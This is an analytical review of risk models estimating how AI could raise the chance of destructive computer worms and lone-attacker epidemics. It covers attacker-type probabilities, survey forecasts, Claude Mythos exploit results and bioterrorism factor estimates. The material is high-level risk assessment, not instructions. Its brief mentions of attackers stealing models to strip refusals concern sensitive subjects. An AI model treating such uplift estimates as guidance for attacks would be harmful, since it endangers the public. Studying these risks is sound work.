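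Johansmeyer's dataset lists much larger figures for older worms: $65 billion for SoBig (2003) and $67 billion for MyDoom (2004). He warns that almost nobody has published the methods behind such numbers, and he took the highest figure where sources disagreed. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

Many of the early figures came from mi2g, a security company that kept its method secret and stood to gain customers from alarming numbers. Its data implied that damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, compared with 1.6-fold in a survey of US organisations that the FBI helped to run. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the figures from before 2005 were at least ten times too high. They still use the dataset to see how often worms occurred and who launched them.

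### The worst case

WannaCry and NotPetya could both have done far more harm. A security researcher triggered a kill switch in WannaCry about seven hours after its release. Russia had aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, and many potential victims of both worms had already installed Microsoft's fix. Halstead and Righetti made three rough estimates of what a worst-case version would have cost in 2017:

- **More time to spread.** WannaCry's infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours. If damage had grown in step, four more hours would have brought it to $21 billion, eight more to $210 billion and thirteen more to $3.9 trillion.
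- **Ukraine's losses everywhere.** If the whole world had lost 0.5% of its GDP, the cost would have been $408 billion.
- **Replacing computers.** A Ukrainian official said NotPetya had destroyed 5% of the country's computers. Halstead and Righetti apply this share to the world's 2 billion computers, at $500 each, and report $25 billion. Those inputs actually multiply to $50 billion.

The higher figures don't account for defenders, who would have disconnected their computers as the news spread. They also don't reflect that a company may have to shut down once a tenth of its computers fail, so failures in the other nine-tenths add less damage. Halstead and Righetti give more weight to a 2019 scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's, in which a worm encrypts 30 million computers or more and costs $85 billion to $193 billion. Their own worst case, on the order of $100 billion, follows Lloyd's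 closely, so it depends on assumptions that Lloyd's did not fully explain.

GovAI considers $10 billion to $150 billion in damage plausible for a worm released today, but it ran the model with a range of $1 billion to $150 billion, which allows for much milder attacks.

### Capability, willingness and damage

The model sorts attackers into five types, based on the same RAND scale that SaferAI used. For each type, it multiplies two probabilities:

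chance of an attack per year = capability × willingness

Capability is the probability that a randomly chosen attacker of that type could make a data-damaging worm within a year. It is the probability of developing an elite exploit multiplied by the probability of doing the rest of the work. Willingness is the probability that at least one attacker of that type would launch a worm if able. The model then calculates the probability that at least one of the five types attacks and multiplies it by the damage from one worm.

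The model covers only the first major worm in a year. A first attack might frighten companies into improving their security, or it might inspire copycats, and Halstead and Righetti saw no good way to model either effect.

The table gives their own median estimates without further progress in AI. The last column multiplies the three before it.

| Attacker | Estimated number | Could develop elite exploits | Could do the rest | Willing | Chance of an attack per year |
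|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | About 1 million | 0% | 1% | 99% | About 0% |
| Lone professional | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Group of ten | 100–1,000 | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| State with teams of 100 | 10–50 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| State with teams of 1,000 | About 5 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

Together these give a chance of about 4% a year. The people most willing to release a worm cannot make one. AI would be dangerous here mainly because it could give them the ability that some states have but rarely want to use.

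### One attacker type worked through

One type of attacker is the lone professional, a broadly competent hacker with up to $10,000 to spend. The chance of an attack from this type is 0.1% × 8% × 85%, or about one in 15,000 a year. If the worm did $10 billion in damage, as NotPetya did, the expected damage would be about $680,000 a year.

Halstead and Righetti then suppose that a study at the end of 2025 has found that, with access to frontier AI, 25% of moderately skilled hackers working alone can develop elite exploits in three months of full-time effort. Like Righetti's model of an epidemic started by a lone attacker, this model starts from an imagined study of people rather than a benchmark score. In the default scenario, anyone can download the AI system, and it has no safeguards.

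Halstead and Righetti do not tabulate each attacker type's capability after uplift, but putting 25% into the example gives a rough idea of the effect. The chance of an attack becomes 25% × 8% × 85%, or 1.7% a year, and the expected damage rises to $170 million. If the same AI also raised the chance of doing the rest of the work from 8% to 50%, the expected damage would be about $1.1 billion. They think an AI good at one kind of programming would probably be good at the other, so a large part of the risk may depend on help that their uplift condition does not cover.

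The model treats all attackers of one type as equally capable, so either all lone professionals can make a worm or none can. But the uplift condition makes only some of them capable. Suppose 50 lone professionals are willing, and each has an independent 2% chance (25% × 8%) of being able to do everything needed to make a worm. The chance that at least one of them can is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, whereas the model would give at most 2%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge in a footnote that it might have been better to include the number of attackers as a separate factor. Leaving it out could make their estimate much too low for the attackers whose abilities the scenario changes.

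Like SaferAI's models, this one leaves out improvements in defence. This pushes the estimate up, because software companies can use the same AI to find flaws too. Halstead and Righetti expect the risk to rise for the first two weeks to three months after such a system is released, because AI can speed up the writing of fixes more easily than it can get people to install them. After that, AI could raise or lower the risk, since companies will also be able to use it to check new software before they sell it.

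### The survey

Halstead and Righetti ran a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute to avoid relying on their own numbers. They invited 33 people and paid them an average of about $700. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered in July and August 2025. Thirteen superforecasters and four experts answered again in a second wave in December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents read a 16-page version of the research that left out Halstead and Righetti's estimates, and they did not discuss their answers with each other.

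The experts were people the authors could easily reach, and some had commented on earlier drafts. The experts' medians for capability and willingness come from the second wave and are based on only four people.

When Halstead and Righetti put the estimates into the model, uplift added roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The uncertainty is large: the top of each group's 90% interval is ten to a hundred times the bottom. They also asked respondents in the first wave to estimate the risk directly, with these median results for 2026:

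| Direct estimate | Group | Baseline | With uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | Experts | About 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a $10 billion worm roughly triples, and Halstead and Righetti describe the rise in total damage as two- to fivefold.

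They do not believe the baseline totals, which are about ten times what the record since 2009 suggests. Estimates for the rarest outcomes probably account for some of the excess. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected total. Few people can reliably tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, but here the difference can change the total by billions of dollars. The ratios are probably more reliable than the totals, because a respondent who overestimates the chance of the worst outcomes is likely to do so both with and without uplift.

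### Why they used two methods

Halstead and Righetti give much the same reasons that Krys and the LessWrong commenter gave for their preferred methods. A model shows where the risk comes from, and direct estimates can account for what the model leaves out. They also kept the model small, citing evidence that simple forecasting models usually do at least as well as complex ones when data are sparse.

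Using both methods comes close to the comparison Krys wanted, but they estimate different things. The model covers one worm and uses the authors' damage figures, while the direct totals cover every worm in the year and use the respondents' figures. Both methods estimate that uplift would add billions of dollars in expected damage, but this does not show which is more accurate.

### Would states and criminals release a worm?

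Respondents mostly agreed that there are so many lone hackers that one would surely release a worm if able. They disagreed much more about organised attackers' willingness to do so, as these median estimates show.

| Attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of ten | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State with teams of 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State with teams of 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

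Halstead and Righetti reason from history and incentives. Russia's NotPetya is the only destructive worm from a top cyber power in 26 years, which suggests a chance of about 4% a year, and it hit Russian companies as well as Ukrainian ones. North Korea has less to fear from a worm that spreads out of control because it has few computers on the internet. But its WannaCry worm raised only about $250,000 in ransoms, while it has stolen up to $1.5 billion in a single targeted theft. Criminal groups worry about the police. The Ukrainian group behind the 2008 worm Conficker never used it for a major attack because the worm had attracted too much attention.

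These are good reasons to expect restraint from a typical group, but willingness here means that at least one group would act. There may be 1,000 groups of ten, some of them terrorists, so 4% looks low. The superforecasters' 90% seems high, since no such group is known to have released a worm meant to cause broad destruction, even when worms were easier to make.

Halstead and Righetti see broad agreement on the size of the risk because the groups' dollar estimates are usually within a factor of ten of each other, but that range still allows very different views. Multiplying the published medians gives an approximate baseline chance of a worm of 4% a year for the authors, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. The authors calculate 13% from the record since 2009. The differences between the groups show why state willingness matters so much. Most of the baseline risk in the experts'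 figures comes from states that can already make elite exploits, and AI can add little to their ability. The authors' own baseline is low, so newly capable lone hackers would increase the risk by a much larger proportion.

### Restricted release and head starts for defenders

Halstead and Righetti also asked how much two policies would reduce the chance of a $10 billion worm, compared with releasing the AI openly without safeguards. Under one policy, the developer keeps control of the system, trains it to refuse requests for exploits and blocks attempts to get around the refusals. Under the other, four large software companies and three vetted groups of security testers get an unrestricted version four months before everyone else.

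The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would lower the risk, but individual answers varied widely and some respondents expected little effect. Respondents thought refusals would mainly stop less skilled attackers, while more capable ones might steal the system, remove its safeguards and sell exploits to others. Several doubted that four months was long enough to fix so much software, and some argued that the open release at the end would undo much of the benefit.

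The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because lone hackers are the attackers who become dangerous in this scenario. A policy that stopped only them could still prevent much of the added risk, provided nobody gave them a stolen system or ready-made exploits. The survey did not ask about permanently combining the two policies, with unrestricted access for defenders and safeguards for everyone else.

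### Claude Mythos and the forecasts

Respondents in the first wave also forecast when AI would reach the uplift condition, and their median dates soon looked too late. The GovAI report's summary gives these medians as 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, while a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030.

Early in 2026, Anthropic asked its model Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws it had found in Firefox, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Given the same flaws, Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April, produced 181 working exploits. Mythos also found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. None of the exploits that Halstead and Righetti reviewed met all four of their conditions for an elite exploit, though some came close.

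Anthropic limited Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations that defend software, many more than the seven in the survey's scenario. It later released Claude Fable, a version with strong cyber safeguards, but suspended it in June after a US export-control directive. By November it had made a newer version public.

In mid-2026, Halstead and Righetti judged that AI had not reached the uplift condition, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public. They could not rule out that an open version would reach it, and they called the survey's dates conservative. Their judgement does not separate whether moderately skilled hackers could develop elite exploits with Mythos from whether such hackers can get it. Answering the first question would require a study of less skilled people, because Anthropic's results came from expert teams with large computing budgets. The answer to the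 second would change as soon as anyone released a comparable model openly.

Only the survey's dates can be checked against Mythos. The estimates of damage with uplift assume a study at the end of 2025 that did not take place, and the baseline estimates assume that AI stopped improving, so neither set describes the actual 2026. Even if the experts' 41% had applied, a year without a $10 billion worm would have been more likely than a year with one.

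Other research has challenged the idea that elite exploits are the bottleneck. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) describes a prototype that uses AI to choose how to attack each computer. The researchers kept it in an isolated virtual environment, and one of them said that it can learn and does not depend on a single weakness, according to Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. Page (2026) reported in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that some experts saw no cause for panic. By October, Anthropic was warning that AI-powered worms could soon spread across smart devices, according to eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026).

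Halstead and Righetti left adaptive worms out of their model, but acknowledged that such worms might become dangerous before AI could develop elite exploits. If a worm can spread by exploiting many ordinary weaknesses, a developer that tests only for elite exploits could miss the danger.

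## GovAI's model of an epidemic started by a lone attacker

Righetti's model estimates the yearly chance that one person, or a group of up to five, will make a virus and start an epidemic with it, and how much AI could raise that chance. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, so he had no real case to base the model on. He and Halstead could base their worm model, published the following year, on two real attacks.

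Righetti defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He models attackers who act without orders from a state or terrorist organisation. He leaves out laboratory accidents, government programmes, anthrax and larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. He chose lone attackers partly because they are the least able to carry out such an attack today, so AI could change their abilities the most. The estimate covers only part of the biological risk from AI, and he suggests treating it as a lower bound for the whole.

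### Six factors and three groups

The model is one multiplication:

expected deaths per year = people × share able to make a virus × share who get past the other obstacles × share who try that year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

"The other obstacles" include getting materials and avoiding the police. A person counts as trying if they put in at least a month of effort. Unlike the worm model, this one includes the number of people, so a small increase in each person's ability can matter a great deal if millions of people gain it.

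Righetti makes separate estimates for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else who could afford an attempt. In his main scenario, AI can coach people through the laboratory work and the planning. The table gives his baseline values, with an arrow wherever AI changes them.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
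|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Get past the other obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The third row of Righetti's summary tables gives the share of people who would succeed, but it is mislabeled as the share who would still be caught or stopped. Righetti presents the numbers as success rates where he derives them, and his totals are consistent only with that reading. If 26% of graduates were stopped and 74% got through, AI would produce more than 3 million capable people, not the 981,000 he reports.

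Righetti writes that he settled on 50% for the less expert groups, but this row of his table has 26%. With 50%, the chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario would be almost 2% a year instead of about 1%.

The next table multiplies the point estimates for each group and compares the totals with the medians from Righetti's Monte Carlo simulation.

| Result | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others | Total | Righetti's median |
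|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people, baseline | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 | 97,500 | 89,000 |
| Capable people, with AI | 39,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 | 1.13 million | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, baseline | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.005% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, with AI | 0.23% | 0.69% | 0.21% | 1.13% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths per year, baseline | 2,900 | 800 | 100 | 3,800 | 2,000 |
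| Expected deaths per year, with AI | 5,900 | 17,200 | 5,200 | 28,200 | 14,000 |

The calculated chance of an epidemic is close to Righetti's figure, but the number of deaths is about twice as high. Most of the gap comes from using 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, which is roughly the mean of a skewed distribution. The median is about 1 million, and 90% of the distribution lies between 100,000 and 10 million. Using the median instead gives about 1,500 deaths a year at baseline and 11,000 with AI, which is closer to his results.

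The figures Righetti calls expected deaths are medians, and the true expected values (the means) would be higher. His 90% intervals run from 146 to 35,000 deaths a year at baseline and from about 1,200 to 305,000 with AI. If the results are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the means are about four times the medians, or around 8,000 and 58,000. On that rough calculation, AI would add closer to 50,000 expected deaths a year than the 12,000 implied by the medians, though in almost every year the actual number would be zero.

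In Righetti's model, AI also changes who the likely attackers are. Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk but only a fifth of the risk with AI, and nearly all the added risk comes from people without a biology PhD. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the danger depends on whom AI helps most, and notes that the average American mass shooter has no particular expertise or resources.

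### A baseline for an attack without precedent

Righetti builds the baseline from historical cases, other crimes, interviews with specialists and forecasts. The number of people is the easiest factor to estimate because governments count degrees. About 435,000 Americans earn a STEM bachelor's degree each year. Righetti multiplies this by 25 years, a figure that allows for smaller classes in the past, by 0.6 for the share of graduates who could afford an attempt, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. The result is 23 million, and he uses 20 million.

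Righetti knew of no published experiment that tested non-experts' chance of success in the laboratory. The specialists he interviewed disagreed strongly, with some saying that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own field and others that most novices could succeed with online courses. In a 2024 study by Rose and colleagues, twelve experts put a novice's chance at 0–5% and a highly skilled person's at 55–75%. Experts' answers in a forecasting survey by Williams and colleagues, which Righetti co-wrote, imply about 1% for graduates and 11% for PhDs. As a rough check, he looked at how often surgeons, glider pilots and people new to ultrasound make mistakes. This gave a similar figure for experts but only 0.02% for novices, and he put little weight on it.

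The other obstacles have no direct data either, so Righetti looked for crimes that pose similar problems:

- **Earlier attempts.** One database lists 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon, of which ten succeeded.
- **Heists.** In a study of 23 elaborate thefts, 18 came off. He treats this as an upper bound, since the thieves had more resources than a lone attacker.
- **Assassinations.** Of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War, two injured their target. He treats this as a lower bound, because presidents have so much protection.

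Only attackers who have already succeeded in the laboratory reach this stage, and they are probably more capable and determined than average. Righetti therefore raises their estimated chance of getting past the other obstacles. The same problem arises with the skilled and unskilled hackers who have to get through two steps of an attack. To keep the model simple, he makes the adjustment by judgement instead of adding a correlation.

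The 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic is harder for outsiders to assess, because Righetti relied heavily on private conversations and withheld details that could help an attacker. He multiplied a 40% chance that at least one known virus would be suitable, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads, and rounded the result up from 16%. The forecasters he surveyed split into two groups on whether a suitable virus exists, so he gave their answers little weight.

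### Uplift as a trial result

Righetti defines uplift as the result of an imagined experiment with people, which avoids SaferAI's step of working out what a benchmark score implies about real attackers. A hundred STEM graduates get three months, a working laboratory and $100,000 to try to make a virus about as complex as influenza, with a cash reward for success. The control group has the internet and AI systems from around 2023. The others have the best current AI, in a version that does not refuse dangerous questions. The threshold is a success rate ten percentage points higher with the newer AI. In the model, graduates' success rate rises from 1% to 11%, an elevenfold increase. If the groups were equal in size, ten points would be a difference of only five successes, though Righetti also asks readers to assume that another team can replicate the result.

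Under a second condition, graduates using AI must write attack plans that judges appointed by the US national security community rate at 7 out of 9 on average. In a 2023 study by Mouton and colleagues, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

Planning help has no visible effect in the model, because the share who get past the other obstacles stays at 26%. Righetti attributes this to two changes that roughly cancel. AI would make planning easier, but the graduates who succeed in the laboratory with its help would be less able than the few who succeed without it. This is plausible, but he doesn't estimate the two effects separately, so the model can't be used to estimate how much risk a developer would remove by blocking planning help alone.

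The trial also differs from real life in how long people keep going. Righetti estimates that of those willing to spend a month on such a project, 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. His baseline of 1% already allows for people giving up, but the ten points from the trial do not, because its participants have three funded months and a reward for finishing. If 11% of those who last three months succeed and everyone else fails, the rate for all graduates who start would be about 3.5%. People who carried on longer would raise that rate, and quick progress with AI might persuade more people to carry on. Even so, adding the full ten points probably overstates what such a trial would show.

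The scenario assumes no safeguards, because Righetti wants to show what safeguards would be worth.

### What drives the increase

Righetti uses the trial result to change only one number in the model and changes the others by judgement. He assumes that AI good enough to help graduates would also help PhDs and people without a science degree, and that more people would try if they thought they could succeed. The table adds these changes to the point estimates one at a time.

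| Change | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' laboratory success rises to 40% | 0.58% |
| Others' laboratory success rises to 1% | 0.68% |
| Graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.13% |

The trial result alone triples the risk. The rest of the sevenfold rise comes from assumptions that the trial would not test. Doubling the attempt rate matters so much because, by then, it applies to a much larger number of capable people.

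Righetti finds the same interaction in his own simulations. Deaths stay below 10,000 a year when he raises only the graduates' laboratory success, even to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raises only their attempt rate, to one per million. When he raises both, deaths exceed 100,000 a year. He warns that ignoring such interactions could lead to a large underestimate.

### How many people would try?

The attempt rate multiplies every other factor in the model, and it has some of the weakest evidence. Most terrorists want attention or political change rather than as many deaths as possible, and an epidemic could kill people on their own side. But a few doomsday cults and people who hate humanity have wanted mass death, and a lone attacker has fewer allies to worry about.

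Righetti's appendix compares several rates, each per person per year:

- **Biological plots.** Thirteen recorded cases between 1993 and 2024 suggest about one in 100 million for STEM graduates.
- **Past terrorists who might have wanted an epidemic.** A review of case histories by Rose Hadshar found the equivalent of about 2.5 cases since 1970, or one in 450 million.
- **Plots against US presidents.** These come to about one in 400 million.
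- **Airline pilots who crash deliberately.** The rate is about one in 3 million pilots, and Righetti expects epidemic terrorism to be at least ten times rarer.

He also estimates how many people hold beliefs that could justify an epidemic and how often people with other extreme beliefs turn violent. These methods give lower figures. Combining the approaches, he concludes in the appendix that about one person in a billion would make a serious attempt in a given year. But the model uses 0.03 per million for graduates, or one in 33 million, which is 30 times higher. The appendix's best guess falls outside the model's 90% range.

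Righetti does not explain the difference. Part of it may be a mistake, because his main text gives the rate of presidential plots as 32 per 400 million people a year, whereas the arithmetic in the appendix gives one. If every group's attempt rate were 30 times lower, AI would add about 400 deaths a year instead of 12,000.

The historical rate may be too low for three reasons. Police do not publicise every plot they stop, and some specialists told Righetti that the true number of American plots involving one poison was more than 30 times the public count. People may also have ignored epidemics as a weapon because starting one was too hard, in which case the historical rate is a poor guide to a world where AI makes it easier. Finally, terrorism comes in waves, and one well-publicised attempt could inspire others.

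The model's rates are still high compared with the historical record. If people who would fail tried as often as people who would succeed, two or three people a year would already be starting work on an epidemic. That would be about 80 people since 1993, compared with 13 recorded cases involving any biological agent other than a toxin. This doesn't refute the model, because most of those 80 might have given up unnoticed after a month, but its rates fit the record only if many attempts went unrecorded.

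### How many would die?

Righetti bases his estimate of deaths on the long record of natural epidemics. Most of his sources and surveys imply an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 400,000 and 1.1 million, so a few extreme cases account for more than half of the total. An attacker might choose a virus that is easy to make over one that is deadly, which would reduce deaths, but would also be trying to cause harm, which would increase them. Righetti treats these two effects as offsetting each other.

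The model counts an outbreak as an epidemic once it kills 10,000 people, but gives only a 5% chance that an epidemic kills fewer than 100,000. Small epidemics are much more common than large ones in nature, so the model's average death toll is probably too high.

The assumed deaths matter even more in a second scenario, in which AI or another technology also helps find viruses more likely to cause a pandemic. Righetti raises the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic to 30% and the deaths per epidemic to 10 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000.

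### From deaths to dollars

Righetti converts the 12,000 extra deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life, the amount a government is willing to spend to prevent one death. US agencies mostly use between $5 million and $9 million. He uses $8.75 million, which brings the total to $105 billion, and rounds this to $100 billion a year.

The choice of value per life matters because most of the victims would live outside the United States. Righetti's appendix also lists a value of $3 million, based partly on data from poorer countries, which would reduce the total to $36 billion. The $100 billion headline figure excludes economic losses, which would add only about $570,000 per death, or $7 billion in total. Because it counts only the value of lives, it isn't directly comparable with the business losses in the cyberattack models. Righetti concludes that AI past both thresholds would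 meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

### The review panel

In March and April 2025, six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Righetti recruited experts he could reach but sought different viewpoints, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters based on their answers in its earlier survey. Reviewers read a draft that explained his reasoning, and he advised them to spend about five hours on their forecasts. They gave a low and a high value for every factor and saw the model's resulting estimate. They then gave their own overall estimate, which could differ from the model's. After reading a summary of the others' answers, they could revise it.

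| Median estimate, baseline → with AI | Righetti | All eleven reviewers | The six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% → 1.05% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 0.2% → 0.6% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 → 14,000 | 2,000 → 8,000 | 5,000 → 7,000 |

The reviewers' baseline is close to Righetti's, but they had read his reasoning first, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. Their disagreement with him about AI's effect is more informative. The full panel's medians imply 6,000 extra deaths a year, half his figure, and the experts' medians imply 2,000. The experts thought AI would raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, compared with his estimate of 981,000.

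The experts' chance of an epidemic triples, while their expected deaths rise by only 40%. With six people, this may just mean that the median answer came from a different person each time. But some reviewers also gave a reason to expect a smaller rise in deaths. Righetti uses the same 20% and 2.5 million for every attacker, whereas both groups thought the chance of an epidemic depended on who made the virus. One person suggested that biologists with PhDs could cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as STEM graduates.

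If the model counted only the PhDs, AI would double the chance of an epidemic, from 0.12% to 0.23% a year, instead of raising it sevenfold. Righetti suggests that future work could vary the number of deaths by type of attacker. That change would probably reduce his estimate more than any other the reviewers proposed.

Several reviewers doubted that people with technical training were more likely to become terrorists, though two argued that they were. Three reviewers thought it too speculative to assume that AI would increase the number of attempts. However, the median superforecaster put the graduates' attempt rate without help from AI about three times higher than Righetti did.

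Several reviewers also questioned whether laboratory success and the other obstacles could be separate factors, and one called them "too intertwined". Righetti responded by asking for the probability of overcoming the other obstacles among people who had already succeeded in the laboratory. He also asked for overall estimates so that reviewers could override the result of multiplying the factors. Individual answers varied so much that some people's ranges for the same factor did not overlap. The top of the panel's typical range was about 10 times the bottom for the number of capable people, 100 times for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 times for deaths.

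### Sceptics of the lone attacker

Some specialists think lone attackers get too much attention. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher. They describe the field as "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model". Mauroni agrees that fear of AI-made pandemics distracts from more obvious threats.

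Righetti says that his scenario is only one of several and that state programmes and anthrax need their own analysis. He starts with lone attackers because better-equipped attackers can already do more, so AI may add less to the risk they pose. This justifies modelling lone attackers but not neglecting the others, because a small increase in the ability of a state or a large group could still matter more. His model covers only lone attackers, so it cannot be used to compare the two.

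Others doubt that AI gives attackers much help. One of Righetti's reviewers wrote that they did not see AI solving a lone attacker's technical problems. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the published evidence by Peppin and colleagues, found no immediate risk from the AI of the time, according to the forum post *how to solve ai biosecurity*. The post adds that by April 2025 OpenAI had concluded that its models were approaching a high level of risk.

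These doubts are about whether AI will reach the thresholds. Righetti estimates what would happen if it did, so a reader can accept his arithmetic and still think the scenario unlikely. Peppin and colleagues also argue that nobody can confidently say whether AI increases biological risk without a sound account of how it would do so. Righetti provides such an account and includes numerical estimates that critics can dispute.

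### Should anyone put numbers on terrorism?

Researchers disagreed about quantifying terrorism risk before they took up AI risk. Brown and Cox warned in *Risk Analysis* that probabilistic risk assessment can mislead people who study terrorism. Aven and Renn favoured a semi-quantitative approach that keeps qualitative judgement alongside the numbers. Righetti points to nuclear terrorism, where Matthew Bunn and John Mueller reached vastly different conclusions from similar models.

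A committee of the US National Academies that reviewed the government's bioterrorism risk assessment held instead that, for policy purposes, every kind of uncertainty must eventually be expressed as a probability. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) sets out quantitative and qualitative frameworks and describes the benefits and limits of each. The December 2023 essay *A Call for a Quantitative Report Card for AI Bioterrorism* had argued that measuring the technical help AI could give an attacker was the highest priority.

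Righetti accepts much of the critics' argument. He calls his estimates subjective, expects some of the uncertainty to remain no matter how much research people do, and wants numbers to supplement qualitative work. But he argues that decisions about AI will rest on assumptions about these factors anyway, and that a simple model at least makes those assumptions visible.

SaferAI's argument that numerical predictions are useful because people can check them is much weaker here. At 0.15% a year, the chance of a century without an attack is about 86%. Even at 1% a year, the chance of ten years without one is about 90%. A decade of observation is therefore unlikely to show whether Righetti's baseline or his AI scenario is closer to the truth, or whether either is wrong by a factor of ten.

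Researchers can test some of the inputs sooner. A trial could measure laboratory success, and exercises with suppliers and police could test the other obstacles. Righetti expects the attempt rate to be harder to estimate, though governments may hold useful private data. He has published the model as an online calculator, so readers can replace the attempt rate he used with the one in his appendix, which lowers the estimated risk.

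## Expert forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics and a laboratory trial that tested them

For the Forecasting Research Institute's study of July 2025, Williams and colleagues asked only for overall estimates, whereas Righetti's reviewers had worked through six factors first. The 46 experts and 22 superforecasters in the study estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached various levels of ability. By the end of that summer, researchers had tested two of the beliefs behind these estimates, about how soon AI would match expert virologists on a written test and how much it would help beginners in a laboratory.

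### The forecasts

Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Williams and colleagues recruited them from leading molecular biology laboratories, a bioengineering consortium, think tanks, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. The group may therefore have been more worried about AI than biologists in general are. According to TIME, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

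It included thirteen scenarios in which AI reached some level of ability in the first three months of 2026. The table gives the median expert's answers for the scenarios that Williams and colleagues emphasised.

| Assumption | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
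| The same, but with safeguards on AI and screening of genetic material orders | 0.4% |

Some of the other abilities raised the forecast by about as much as the troubleshooting test did. The superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts', unlike in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. Williams found in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in that tournament mostly gave lower chances of a biological catastrophe than experts did, though their median for natural disease was slightly higher.

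Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a later survey in which 77 people answered almost the same question. The median was again 0.3%, but the answers varied widely. A quarter were at or below 0.005%, equivalent to one such epidemic every 20,000 years, and another quarter were at or above 1%, equivalent to one every century.

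The later survey counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Its 0.3% therefore covers many more causes than Righetti's 0.15%, which is only for lone attackers, although an epidemic needs to kill only 10,000 people to count in his estimate. In late 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a consensus forecast of a 7% chance that human bioengineering would cause a major outbreak before 2030, but that question was broader and also counted diseases of animals or plants.

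The 0.4% in the last row of the table assumes that developers keep frontier models closed, so that nobody can download them, and protect them against attempts to bypass their refusals. It also assumes that the law requires companies that make custom genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together these measures remove about nine-tenths of the increase from 0.3% to 1.25%. The figure does not show how much of that reduction would come from the AI safeguards, because screening would also obstruct attackers who use no AI.

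### What a conditional forecast measures

A conditional forecast is the probability someone gives to an event, assuming that something else has happened. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% probably reflects more than the effect of AI's skill at virology troubleshooting, because a world in which AI has that skill by early 2026 would probably differ from other worlds in many other ways.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will progress slowly, with a 0.1% yearly risk of an epidemic, and a 20% chance that it will progress quickly, with a 1.1% yearly risk. Her overall forecast is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1.1%, or 0.3%. She expects AI to match the virologists only if progress is quick, so her forecast if AI does match them is 1.1%, almost four times her overall forecast. She could give this higher forecast even if she thought troubleshooting advice was useless to attackers and all the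 extra risk came from other things AI would be able to do by 2028.

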